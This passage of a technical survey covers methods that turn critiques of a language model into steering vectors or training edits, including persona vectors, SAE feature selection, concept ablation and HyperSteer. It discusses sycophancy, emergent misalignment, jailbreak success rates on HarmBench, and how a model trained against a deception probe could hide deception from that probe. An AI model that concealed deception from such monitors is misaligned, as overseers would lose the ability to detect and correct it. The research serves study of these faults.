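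Steering with the hallucination vector had a larger effect on compliance with harmful requests, which it wasn't meant to change. On HarmBench, which measures this compliance, the success rate of attacks fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama. Most of the fall occurred at steering strengths where the hallucination score was still above 96. Tang and colleagues suspect that the persona vectors overlap with refusal. They also note that training on the hallucination data had probably weakened refusals, so the steering may partly have undone that damage. MMLU accuracy barely changed, so testing only general ability would not have revealed the change in compliance. Each result comes from a single training run, but the falls are large and appear in all three models.

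### Starting from a critique instead of a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues started from general traits. A critique such as "you agreed with me although I was wrong" is about one answer, so someone has to turn it into a general trait before their procedure can begin.

A vector computed from many conversations averages out accidental details, provided that they vary independently of the fault. Subtracting the activations of a single corrected answer from those of the criticised one might seem simpler, but the difference would also include the numbers in the two answers, 6 and 5, and any other accidental differences in wording.

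Generalising the complaint means choosing a description, and a familiar label can be misleading. Anthropic glosses sycophancy as "insincere flattery", but the user in the running example complained about agreement. An edit can reduce one much more than the other. Perin and colleagues edited Llama's weights with its sycophancy vectors and reduced the judge's sycophancy score from 92.1 to 14.6, but the same kind of edit lowered agreement by only 3 to 8 percentage points on three tests of whether the model sides with a user's stated opinion.

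*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found a similar split. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B on maths problems where the user's proposed solution was always correct, which taught the model to accept wrong solutions too. Following the same reasoning as preventative steering, they then added instructions to the training prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour. Most instructions to treat the user as correct reduced later agreement with wrong solutions. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not this agreement.

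A better description for the complaint in the running example would be "accepts a user's false claim even though the model would answer correctly if asked neutrally". The questions would then need to include both true and false claims by the user, and the judge would need a label for each claim.

Accurate labels alone won't keep ordinary agreement out of the vector. Suppose activations contain separate contributions a for agreeing with the user, w for the user being wrong, and s for giving in. Sycophantic agreement contributes a + w + s, and correcting a wrong user contributes w. Their difference is a + s, which still contains ordinary agreement. Agreeing with a user who is right contributes a, and disagreeing with that user contributes nothing. Subtracting this second difference leaves

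[(a + w + s) − w] − [a − 0] = s

The calculation assumes that the contributions are additive, which a researcher would have to check. It also requires answers that contradict a correct user, and those may be rare unless the model is prompted to give them.

System prompts may also affect what the vector represents. In the standard procedure, the model processes each answer with the system prompt still in its context. The two sides therefore differ in their instructions as well as their answers, and the vector may partly represent being told to behave badly. Another result from Perin and colleagues is consistent with this. When they used a system prompt to ask Qwen for sycophancy, it scored 64.7. A weight edit made to suppress sycophancy cut that score to 3.1, and one made to suppress hallucination cut it nearly as far, to 6.6. If both vectors partly represent obeying a prompt that requests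 a bad trait, either edit would weaken that obedience. The traits may also overlap, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A researcher could remove the system prompt before running the answers back through the model, although the answers may still echo its wording. It would be cleaner to use answers given without special instructions, asking the same question many times and sorting the answers by whether the model gave in. This works only if the model gives in some of the time but not always.

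Subtracting one projection from another, as the projection difference does, would help with the final check. The criticised answer should project further along the vector than a corrected answer to the same message. If both project equally far, the vector probably reflects the conversation rather than the fault.

### Learning the direction from labelled prompts

A difference of means finds a concept only if the two groups have different averages. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) uses a recursive feature machine, which can also find concepts when the groups differ in more complicated ways. Its input is a list of prompts, each labelled 1 if it has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and as few as 64 prompts can be enough. At every layer, it trains a separate predictor on the activation at each prompt's last token.

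The predictor compares a new activation x with each training activation z, and training examples close to x count most towards the prediction. The measure of closeness is

K_M(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)) / L)

where L sets how quickly closeness fades with distance and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. At first M treats all directions alike. The machine then alternates between two steps.

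1. Fit the predictor f to the labels, using the current M.
2. Compute the gradient of f at every training activation. Replace M with the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ, a matrix that is large in the directions where the prediction changes most.

After several rounds, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the single direction to which the predictions are most sensitive.

A two-dimensional example shows what this adds. Suppose prompts with the concept have activations (2, 0) and (−2, 0), while those without it have activations (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. A predictor that rises on either side of the centre might have gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). These cancel when averaged, but ∇f ∇fᵀ is the same for both, with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the axis along which the predictor changes. This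 axis can help detect the concept but not steer towards it, because adding (1, 0) would strengthen the concept on one side and weaken it on the other.

An eigenvector's sign is also arbitrary. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) adds attention-guided extraction to methods of this kind and sets the sign by correlation with the labels. Its examples come from prompts with and without an added prefix, so a vector made this way could pick up the prefix's wording, much as a persona vector could pick up the system prompt's.

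For detection, Beaglehole and colleagues combine the predictors from all layers. On HaluEval, a test of recognising hallucinated answers, their method reached 93.8% accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B, while asking the model directly reached 60.0%. Most of the gain came from reading the activations rather than from their specific method, since ordinary logistic regression combined across layers reached 93.5%. On FAVA, a second hallucination test, their method scored 68.4% and logistic regression 61.4%, but results varied by about 4 points between random splits of the data.

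To steer a model, the team adds a vector at every layer and every token. Their demonstrations include switching between human languages and writing in Shakespearean English, alone or together with a second concept. The version that *Science* published in 2026 extended the test to 512 concepts. Radhakrishnan, one of its authors, told MIT News that models don't actively expose all the concepts they contain, and that the method can activate these concepts in ways that prompting can't.

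That breadth would be useful for critiques, which can concern almost anything. But the machine learns from labelled prompts, and someone still has to create them from the complaint. The vector also stays the same whatever the prompt. According to UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*, the researchers' next steps include adapting the steering to specific inputs.

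### A vector from a single word

The cheapest recipe needs only a word. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives a model the prompt "Tell me about {word}." and records the activation at the token just before the answer. He then subtracts the average activation for the same prompt with other words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies the recipe to 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, with 100 unrelated nouns as the baseline:

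v_word = h("Tell me about word") − average of h("Tell me about other word") over 100 other words

The subtraction removes what all such prompts share, including the request for an explanation. It needs no judge and no sampled answers.

Lindsey used the vectors to study whether models can notice changes to their own activations. He told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might inject a thought, added the vector for one of 50 words, and asked whether the model detected anything. At the best layer and strength, the model reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Random vectors worked less well. When their length matched that of a concept vector at four times the usual strength, the model reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials.

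The model often named the right word, so the vectors evidently carry the word's meaning. At high strengths, the subject took over the model's output, and the vector for "dust" made it report a speck of dust. For a critique, though, the subject is the wrong target. "Tell me about sycophancy" should produce a vector for sycophancy as a topic, which might score high on an essay about flattery and low on an answer that accepts 18 − 12 = 5 without correcting it. Lindsey didn't test whether such a vector would make a model more sycophantic or only more likely to talk about sycophancy. The persona procedure has an advantage here because it takes activations from answers in which the model behaves sycophantically, whether or not they mention the word.

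## Matching a complaint to labelled features in a training update

The persona procedure requires a new vector for every complaint. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) already has thousands of features, usually with text labels, so a researcher could search the labels for any that fit the complaint. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes using such a search to control what a model learns during training.

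In the essay's example, a model is trained on many texts in which it does basic maths while talking like a pirate. The training makes it better at maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. A user then says, "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate". Goodfire wants to turn that sentence into a change in the model's weights that removes the pirate speech and keeps the maths skill.

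### Splitting the gradient

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, which is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. Goodfire takes the gradient of the loss with respect to each activation and computes its inner product with each SAE feature's vector. This is the same calculation as in TCAV, with the loss in place of the class score and the feature's vector in place of the concept vector. Goodfire then weights each result by how active the feature is on the token and averages over the tokens.

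For a text of T tokens, let d_j be the vector of feature j, z_(t,j) its activity on token t, and g_t the gradient at that token. The feature's score is

A_j = (1/T) Σ_t z_(t,j) (d_j · g_t)

The essay describes this calculation in words and doesn't give a sign convention. Here g_t is the gradient of the loss, so a negative score means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss, and training tends to strengthen it. A positive score means training tends to weaken it.

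Suppose each activation has three numbers and the dictionary has three features: pirate speech (1, 0, 0), arithmetic (0, 1, 0) and sentences that begin with "So" (0, 0, 1). The text has two tokens, with gradients (−0.6, −0.5, −0.2) and (−0.2, −0.4, 0.3).

| Feature | Activity on token 1 | Activity on token 2 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech | 2 | 0.5 | (2 × −0.6 + 0.5 × −0.2) / 2 | −0.65 |
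| Arithmetic | 0 | 3 | (0 × −0.5 + 3 × −0.4) / 2 | −0.6 |
| Begins with "So" | 1 | 0 | (1 × −0.2 + 0 × 0.3) / 2 | −0.1 |

All three scores are negative, so training on this text would strengthen all three features. Goodfire's real example has the same problem of strengthening unintended features. Besides maths and pirate speech, the text strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So".

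The method could also miss a behaviour that training would switch on for the first time. In the table, the loss would fall quickly if the arithmetic feature became active on the first token, but its activity there is 0, so this effect adds nothing to the score.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) uses almost the same formula and explains what it estimates. Removing feature j from an activation changes the activation by −z_j d_j. For a small change, the gradient g gives the approximate effect on the output, so z_j (d_j · g) is roughly the output with the feature minus the output without it. In the paper, the output is a model's score for whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. On 30 documents, ranking features by this estimate closely matched ranking them by the effect of actually removing each one, with a correlation of 0.976. The estimate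 also takes much less compute, because one backward pass through the model is enough to score every feature in the dictionary. The model is a small classifier of medical notes, so the approximation may be less accurate for the training loss of a large language model.

Even an accurate score only describes activations on one text. It doesn't show how the weights will change or how that change will affect other conversations. Goodfire itself calls the method "somewhat hacky" and says that researchers have paid little attention to interpreting gradients.

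### What the essay shows and what came later

Once the features have scores, Goodfire uses the complaint to pick out those whose automatically written labels relate to pirate speech. The essay doesn't give a rule for deciding which labels match, though a person or a language model could read through them. Goodfire also imagines a language model that makes this selection for every training example, using a written constitution instead of a user's complaint to decide what the trained model should learn.

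A selective training algorithm would then leave out the changes that correspond to the matched features. It could even reverse them, so that pirate text would train the model to stop talking like a pirate. The essay says that suitable algorithms exist, but it doesn't describe one or show a model trained this way on the pirate text. It demonstrates only the split of the gradient. It also acknowledges that the toy problem has ordinary solutions, such as writing each maths answer with and without pirate speech and training the model to prefer the plain version. The proposed method would need no extra data and could make a separate choice for each example.

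Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, from June 2026, comes closer to this. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Before training, Goodfire runs the pairs through the model and uses the concepts the model computes to predict which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken. These predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models later learned (R² of 0.9).

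Goodfire tested the method on a known fault by adding references to goblins to some of the training answers. After ordinary DPO, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including in unrelated contexts. Goodfire reports that its pipeline found the goblin concept and that changing the data or the training removed the fault.

Faults that the team hadn't planted were harder to fix. On Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs, DPO left sycophancy roughly unchanged overall but made the model praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions. The method found this pattern, which the general sycophancy tests had missed, but the interventions couldn't fully remove it, and they only partly reduced the number of made-up web links. A complaint such as "you agreed with me although I was wrong" may be more like the physics case than the goblins, because the fault depends on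 the context and isn't marked by a particular word.

The June work also starts from a dataset, so nobody had to match a user's complaint to a concept. Goodfire eventually wants to start from a plain-language description of the desired model, but no title on its research list up to June 2026 is about learning from a written complaint. The company also sells the platform that includes these tools, and outside researchers would need to repeat the results.

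A simpler way to keep a model from learning something unwanted is to delete the examples that teach it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (April 2026) studied a version of OLMo 2 7B that had begun to comply with harmful requests after DPO. The researchers used probes to find the training examples responsible, removed them and retrained the model, which significantly reduced the behaviour. Deletion wouldn't work for the pirate text, because the same examples also teach the maths.

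### Why removing the direction can fail

The obvious way to leave out the pirate speech is to project it out of the gradient. In the toy example, training would move the first activation along (0.6, 0.5, 0.2), the direction opposite to its gradient. Removing the pirate part leaves (0, 0.5, 0.2).

Goodfire says that this eventually fails if the training data requires the concept, because the model learns another way to express it. Suppose a fourth feature, for nautical slang, has the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6). The remaining step still moves the activation 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 along this vector. The training text contains as much pirate speech as before, so any change that helps the model predict that speech will lower the loss. The essay states the eventual failure as a finding but doesn't include an experiment.

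Concept ablation fine-tuning seems to contradict this account, since it projects out unwanted concepts and often works. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) tests this three-step method on emergent misalignment, a side effect of training on a narrow task. For example, models that learn to write code with security holes also start giving harmful answers, such as recommending self-harm, to unrelated questions.

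1. Find directions linked to the unwanted concept. The researchers either used SAE features or compared the model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning and took the principal components, the directions along which the differences varied most. They then read examples of text that scored high or low on each direction.
2. Fine-tune the original model again while removing the chosen directions from its activations. This also removes them from the gradients.
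3. Stop removing them once training is over, and use the model normally.

Some of the chosen directions were active on text about violence, illegal activities or secrets. With principal components, the method made misaligned answers 18 times rarer in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 times rarer in Mistral-Small-24B, and the models could still write insecure code. To check whether the models had simply learned less, the researchers compared them with models trained on fewer examples, which were much more misaligned at the same level of insecure coding. Removing random directions helped less than removing the chosen ones.

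The two accounts are compatible if the data doesn't require the unwanted concept. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming hostile to users, so it can still fit the data when the misaligned directions are unavailable. But it can't predict pirate speech without representing pirate speech somehow. Likewise, if a dataset consists of answers that give in to users who are wrong, a model has to learn to give in to fit the data, and ablation may only move the behaviour elsewhere. Preventative steering avoids this conflict by adding the unwanted direction during training.

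kh4dien and colleagues also tested tasks in which a misleading cue was present in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, but the training sentences always matched gender stereotypes about jobs. The researchers then reversed the cue in the test questions. In some of these tasks, ablation raised accuracy from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, and SAE features worked better than principal components. It failed when the model had to distinguish questions about subject-verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because the researchers couldn't find separate features for the two. They warn that a model may find ways around the removed directions, or learn a different unwanted lesson that nobody thought to remove.

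Choosing the directions took a lot of manual reading, and automatic labelling wasn't as good. Mu and Chen instead had a language model choose the features. It read the passages that most activated each SAE feature in a model for medical notes, and judged whether the feature was relevant to predicting death or reflected an artefact such as boilerplate. Mu and Chen then subtracted every artefact feature while fine-tuning the layers above the SAE, and kept the lower layers fixed so that they couldn't learn to encode the artefacts differently. The resulting models predicted deaths better than ordinary fine-tuned ones. This is closer than the pirate example to a full test of choosing features by their meaning and training a model accordingly. However, the subtraction stays in place when the model is in use, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn one lesson from a text and permanently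 ignore another.

### Splitting changes to the weights

Goodfire's scores describe how the training text would change activations, whereas *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) works directly with changes to the weights. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instruction-answer pairs and computed, for each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the trainable weights. Some directions in weight space affect the loss far more than others, so the method first rescales the gradients to even this out. It then learns a dictionary of 500 vectors, called atoms, and rewrites each gradient as a sum of a few of them.

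A researcher finds out what an atom stands for by reading the training pairs that use it most. Rosser also measured the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of those pairs. Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 scored above 0.1. The highest-scoring atoms corresponded to routine tasks such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic. Rosser considers most of the others to be noise or overly broad mixtures.

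Adding an atom to the weights, or subtracting it, changed the model's behaviour. Rosser tried five atoms at several strengths on 100 questions each.

| Atom | Before | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 58% | 59% | 8% |
| Code | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Yes/no answers | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| "Refusal" | 50% | 55% | 0% |

Someone who has already found the right atom could therefore turn a complaint about too many bullet points into a change in the weights. The pirate example lacks this step. But Rosser didn't start from complaints, and the tests used simple text patterns to detect formatting. The sign of each atom is also arbitrary, so a user would have to try both adding and subtracting the atom.

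The label on the "refusal" atom can mislead, because its training pairs are ones where the instruction lacks some content and the model asks the user to provide it. Subtracting this behaviour made the model answer "Okay." to incomplete requests. If a user complained that the model refused too many reasonable requests, a search for "refusal" would find this atom, and subtracting it would stop the model asking for missing information.

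### Do the labels pick the right features?

SAE labels have a similar weakness. They describe what activates a feature, which may be a poor guide to its effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make the model write certain words.

One example is a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that is active on the word "primary". Boosting it moderately had no clear effect, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Boosting a feature in layer 22 worked much better. At the right strength, it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

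To find output features, the team first works out which 20 tokens a feature's vector would promote if the model's final layer read it directly. They then boost the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and look at the promoted token that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next word. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) · p

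output score = P with the feature boosted − P without it

Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and boosting the feature moves "hair" from rank 500 with probability 0.0001 to rank 10 with probability 0.2. P rises from 0.00005 to 0.198, so the output score is about 0.198.

Features in the first half of the model mostly had output scores near zero, while high scores appeared in roughly the last third. High input and output scores rarely occurred in the same feature. So an early-layer feature whose label matches a complaint perfectly may detect the subject of the complaint without letting researchers change the behaviour. The output score works for concepts with typical words, such as hair or pirate speech, but is less suited to agreeing with a wrong user, which could involve almost any words.

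Feature selection became a concern because SAEs had done badly on AxBench, Wu and colleagues' 2025 test of steering methods. In AxBench, a language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the requested concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is low if any of them is low. Arad and colleagues list the AxBench scores for Gemma-2-9B next to their own.

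| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, as tested in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, tested by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

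Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. Part of the gain didn't come from filtering, since their scores were already higher than AxBench's before they filtered the features. At layer 31, filtering raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. The filtered scores also cover only the features that passed, so they leave out cases where the one feature that matches a complaint fails the filter and the researcher has no feature to steer with.

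*Steering LLMs?*, a May 2026 reply by Jørgensen and Hansen, puts more of the blame on the labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They checked which SAE features were active on posts with each tag and kept the 50 closest matches per site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several sites, the features then scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so features with better labels often had the expected effect even without it.

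Prompting still did better than the SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen think this comparison is somewhat unfair, because developers train models to follow prompts, but they also describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model. Their tags are mostly topics. Making a model mention baseball is easier to define and check than making it stop giving in to users, so the result doesn't show whether labels work for complaints about behaviour.

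A single label may also cover only part of a concept, because SAEs often split a concept into several similar features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found that the features that differed most between good and bad examples weren't always the best set to steer with. When they replaced the lower half of the top 100 features with random lower-ranked ones, some of the new sets worked better. Their method adds features whose vectors are close to those of the top-ranked ones. In Llama-2-7B, this raised the success rate at making text less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3% with one selection rule, although many of the other gains were under two percentage points. For the pirate complaint, the equivalent would be to include features for nautical slang even if their labels don't mention pirates.

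The dictionary may also lack the feature. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Features that Make a Difference* that ordinary SAEs learn to reconstruct activations without regard to their effect on the output, so they tend to neglect weak but influential features. In a large dictionary, some label may also fit a complaint by chance.

### Features that predict errors and features that cause them

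Researchers could skip the labels and look for features that are more active when the model makes a mistake. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues tested this approach in an October 2026 audit, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They gave Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, using several prompt formats and answer orders. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, a classifier that read the SAE features would rate the wrong one as more likely to be wrong about 72% of the time.

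Many of the predictive features tracked something irrelevant, such as the letter of the correct option, the prompt format or the order of the answers. The team removed the features that depended most on these and kept 55 to test. They weakened or strengthened one feature at a time on the tokens of the question or the answer options. Of 41,280 such edits, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 turned a right answer into a wrong one. Editing the chosen features corrected errors more often than editing random ones (0.19% of initially wrong cases compared with 0.06%), but the edits were not useful for repairing the model.

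The team also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting made-up answers. Its features changed the model's preference between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one about 11 times as much as the team's own features did at the last token of the prompt. But 95.5% of them failed the check for irrelevant patterns, and they didn't correct errors significantly more often. A feature can therefore predict a fault and strongly affect the output without causing the fault. The audit tested single features in two small models, so it doesn't show whether changing a group of features would correct more answers.

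Some researchers now question whether a separate dictionary is needed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claimed that most neurons in large models are already interpretable. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which looked separately at the positive and negative side of each neuron, he estimated that about 90% had one main function. Some researchers welcomed this as a historic result, while others called it solid but overstated and objected to comparing it with much lower estimates from earlier studies. If the claim holds up, researchers could match complaints to labelled neurons, but they would still have to test whether those neurons caused the fault. Cammarata expects a broad concept such as deception to have several finer parts, so one matching neuron might not be enough.

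### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Critics of Goodfire's plan call it an instance of the "most forbidden technique", which means training a model against the tool meant to reveal its faults. Suppose developers train a probe to detect deception and penalise the model whenever the probe detects it. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest, or by representing deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. In the second case, the developers have a deceptive model and a probe that no longer works. Selecting updates by SAE labels might have a similar result if the model came to represent pirate speech in directions that nobody had labelled.

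Goodfire accepts that the simplest version fails. In that version, the training signal passes back through the probe, so the model directly learns which activations to avoid. Goodfire argues that fairly simple changes can prevent this failure, and cites its own work on hallucination. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to flag claims that the model may have made up. It then uses the probe's readings as rewards in reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to correct its answers when it is unsure of the facts.

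The probe reads a frozen copy of the model, whose activations on a given text don't change during training, so the trained model can only earn a better reward by writing different text. It could still learn to write false claims that the copy fails to recognise. According to Goodfire, the method kept reducing hallucination over billions of tokens of training. The probe could also still detect hallucinations from the trained model's own activations, which is evidence that the model hadn't learned to hide them.

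This result doesn't directly support the pirate proposal, which selects parts of an update to apply instead of rewarding answers. That selection doesn't reward a model for fooling a probe. But if the training text is full of pirate speech, the loss still rewards the model for producing it by some other route. Goodfire says models haven't learned to get around its methods in the experiments so far. Critics can reasonably reply that a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might.

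The other objection is that a tool used to shape a model's training can no longer serve as an independent test of that model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed using interpretability as such a test on finished models. Goodfire suggests using different tools for training and testing. Tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, could guide training, while developers could reserve slower ones, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, for a thorough test before release. Goodfire calls this solution hypothetical and acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so if one misses a fault, the others could too.

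## HyperSteer: a network that turns text into a steering vector

The persona procedure samples and judges about 2,000 answers for every new trait, and a search through SAE labels fails if the dictionary has no suitable feature. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to produce steering vectors from text. Once trained, this network needs only a description in words to produce a new vector. Researchers call such a network a hypernetwork because its output serves as part of another network.

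### From a prompt to a vector

HyperSteer takes two texts. The base prompt x is the user's request, such as "Explain how to sort lists of numbers." The steering prompt s describes what the answer should contain, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the model it will steer. It processes the steering prompt, and a small MLP turns its final activation at the last token into a vector Δ of the same length as the steered model's activations. The researchers add this vector to the residual stream at layer 20, at every token:

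h′ = h + Δ(s, x)

They tried three versions, which differ in their access to the base prompt.

- The no-context version reads only the steering prompt, so it gives the same vector for every question.
- The in-context version reads the steering prompt and the base prompt as one text.
- The cross-attention version reads the steering prompt, and each of its layers can also draw on the steered model's own activations for the base prompt.

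During training, the steered model's weights stay fixed. Each training example has a steering prompt, a base prompt and an answer y in which GPT-4o-mini included the requested content. Training adjusts the hypernetwork so that its vector makes this answer more probable:

L = −Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_(i−1), with Δ(s, x) added)

Suppose the answer has two tokens, and the steered model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is 0.69 + 2.30 = 2.99. A vector that raises the second probability to 0.4 lowers the loss to 1.61, whatever direction it points in.

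The training data contain about 16,000 steering prompts, each paired with 72 base prompts, which makes more than a million examples. All the steering prompts come from SAE feature labels. Typical ones are "references to Java interfaces and their implementations" and "mathematical symbols or notation".

### Scores on new steering prompts

Sun and colleagues tested HyperSteer on AxBench, where scores range from 0 to 2. They used 500 steering prompts from the training data and 500 new ones, all paired with new base prompts. ReFT-r1, the best earlier steering method on AxBench, trains a separate vector for each concept, so it has no score for the new steering prompts.

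| Method | Gemma-2-2B, seen | Gemma-2-2B, new | Gemma-2-9B, seen | Gemma-2-9B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, no context | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, in-context | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

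On steering prompts it had not seen in training, the cross-attention version did better than ReFT-r1, even though ReFT-r1 was tested on concepts it had trained on. The cross-attention version roughly matched prompting on seen steering prompts but fell behind on new ones. Only the no-context version gives a single vector per concept, which a researcher would want for comparing answers. On new steering prompts, it did worse than ReFT-r1 in the smaller model and about as well in the larger one.

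Scores on new prompts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training prompts, so each further gain requires several times more data. However, the computation per concept falls as training prompts are added. Training one ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion arithmetic operations. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve to HyperSteer's computation per concept, and it drops below the ReFT-r1 figure at about 285 training prompts and levels off near 88 trillion operations.

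### Rewriting a critique as a steering prompt

HyperSteer can produce a vector for a new complaint without new examples or further training. Someone writes a steering prompt, and one pass through the hypernetwork gives the vector. A different target model would need its own hypernetwork.

But a critique needs rewriting before it can serve as a steering prompt. If a researcher entered "you agreed with me although I was wrong" unchanged, the vector might make the model apologise or talk about being wrong. The researcher could instead describe the fault, as in "agree with the user's claim even when it is false", and subtract the resulting vector, or describe the repair, as in "correct the user's false claims", and add the vector. Sun and colleagues only tested adding content, so it is unclear whether subtraction would work.

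The training prompts also mostly name things that are visible in the answer, such as code or legal terms. AxBench would be a poor measure of giving in to the user, because the judge that rates the concept sees the answer but not the user's message. The HyperSteer paper doesn't test the method on real critiques, and no one else seems to have published such a test. The paper does suggest collecting concepts from people instead of relying on SAE labels.

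### Producing an effect or matching a representation

The training loss depends only on the steered model's output, so a vector can have a low loss without pointing in the direction the model uses to represent the concept.

Suppose a model gives in to the user whenever h₁ + 2h₂ is high, where h₁ and h₂ are the first two numbers in its activation. In ordinary conversations h₂ is always 0, so the model gives in when h₁ is high, and the difference of means points along (1, 0, 0). Adding (1, 0, 0) raises the sum by 1, while adding (0, 1, 0) raises it by 2, so training for the effect would favor the second vector. But the second vector's cosine similarity with the difference of means is 0, and every real answer in which the model gave in would score 0 on it, so it couldn't be used to find the fault.

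Something similar happens in real models. The role vectors that Kelkar and colleagues tested reduced sycophancy, even though they had little similarity to the sycophancy vector.

Two of HyperSteer's design choices make a mismatch more likely. AxBench includes answers without the concept for training detectors, but HyperSteer leaves them out because it studies only steering. The target answers also come from GPT-4o-mini, so the vectors push the model towards another model's writing. Training on Gemma's own answers gave lower scores, though this may be partly because GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

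A researcher could check for a mismatch by comparing the generated vector with a difference of means for the same concept.

1. Collect answers with and without the fault, including look-alikes such as genuine agreement, and compute their difference of means at the layer where HyperSteer adds its vector.
2. Generate vectors from the steering prompt for many base prompts and average them. Subtract the average vector for unrelated steering prompts.
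3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two results. Compare it with the similarity for mismatched pairs, such as the generated vector for giving in and the difference of means for legal terms.
4. Project fresh answers onto the generated vector and see whether the faulty ones score higher.

The subtraction in step 2 is needed because the cross-attention version produces partly similar vectors for different concepts, which Sun and colleagues attribute to shared wording and structure in the prompts. Mismatched pairs matter because a similarity can be far above chance and still be small. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero. A similarity of 0.2 would be far above that, yet only 4% of the generated vector's squared length would lie along the difference of means. A low similarity could also mean that the difference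 of means is the faulty vector, and step 4 helps determine which one is at fault.

This check needs labelled examples, which HyperSteer is meant to do without. It would still be worth running on a few hundred known concepts to learn how far to trust the vectors for new ones.

The HyperSteer paper doesn't report such a comparison. The closest experiment trained the no-context version to copy existing ReFT-r1 vectors. If Δ* is the ReFT-r1 vector, the loss was

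L = 1 − cos(Δ, Δ*) + ‖Δ − Δ*‖²

On a small test with ten concepts, this version scored 0.511 on seen prompts and 0.375 on new ones, while training on the output scored 0.517 and 0.340. Copying vectors worked about as well as training on the output, but the paper doesn't report whether the two methods produce similar vectors. The same loss could train a hypernetwork to copy difference-of-means vectors, which would tie its output more closely to the model's own activations. Those vectors steer poorly on AxBench, so the result would probably be better for detection than for steering.

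### FLAS: a path instead of a vector

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, argue that adding one fixed vector is too restrictive. Their method, flow-based activation steering (FLAS), moves an activation in several steps and recomputes the direction each time. A small network v, about the size of one transformer layer, takes the current activation h_k, the time t_k and a description c of the concept:

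h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, t_k, c)

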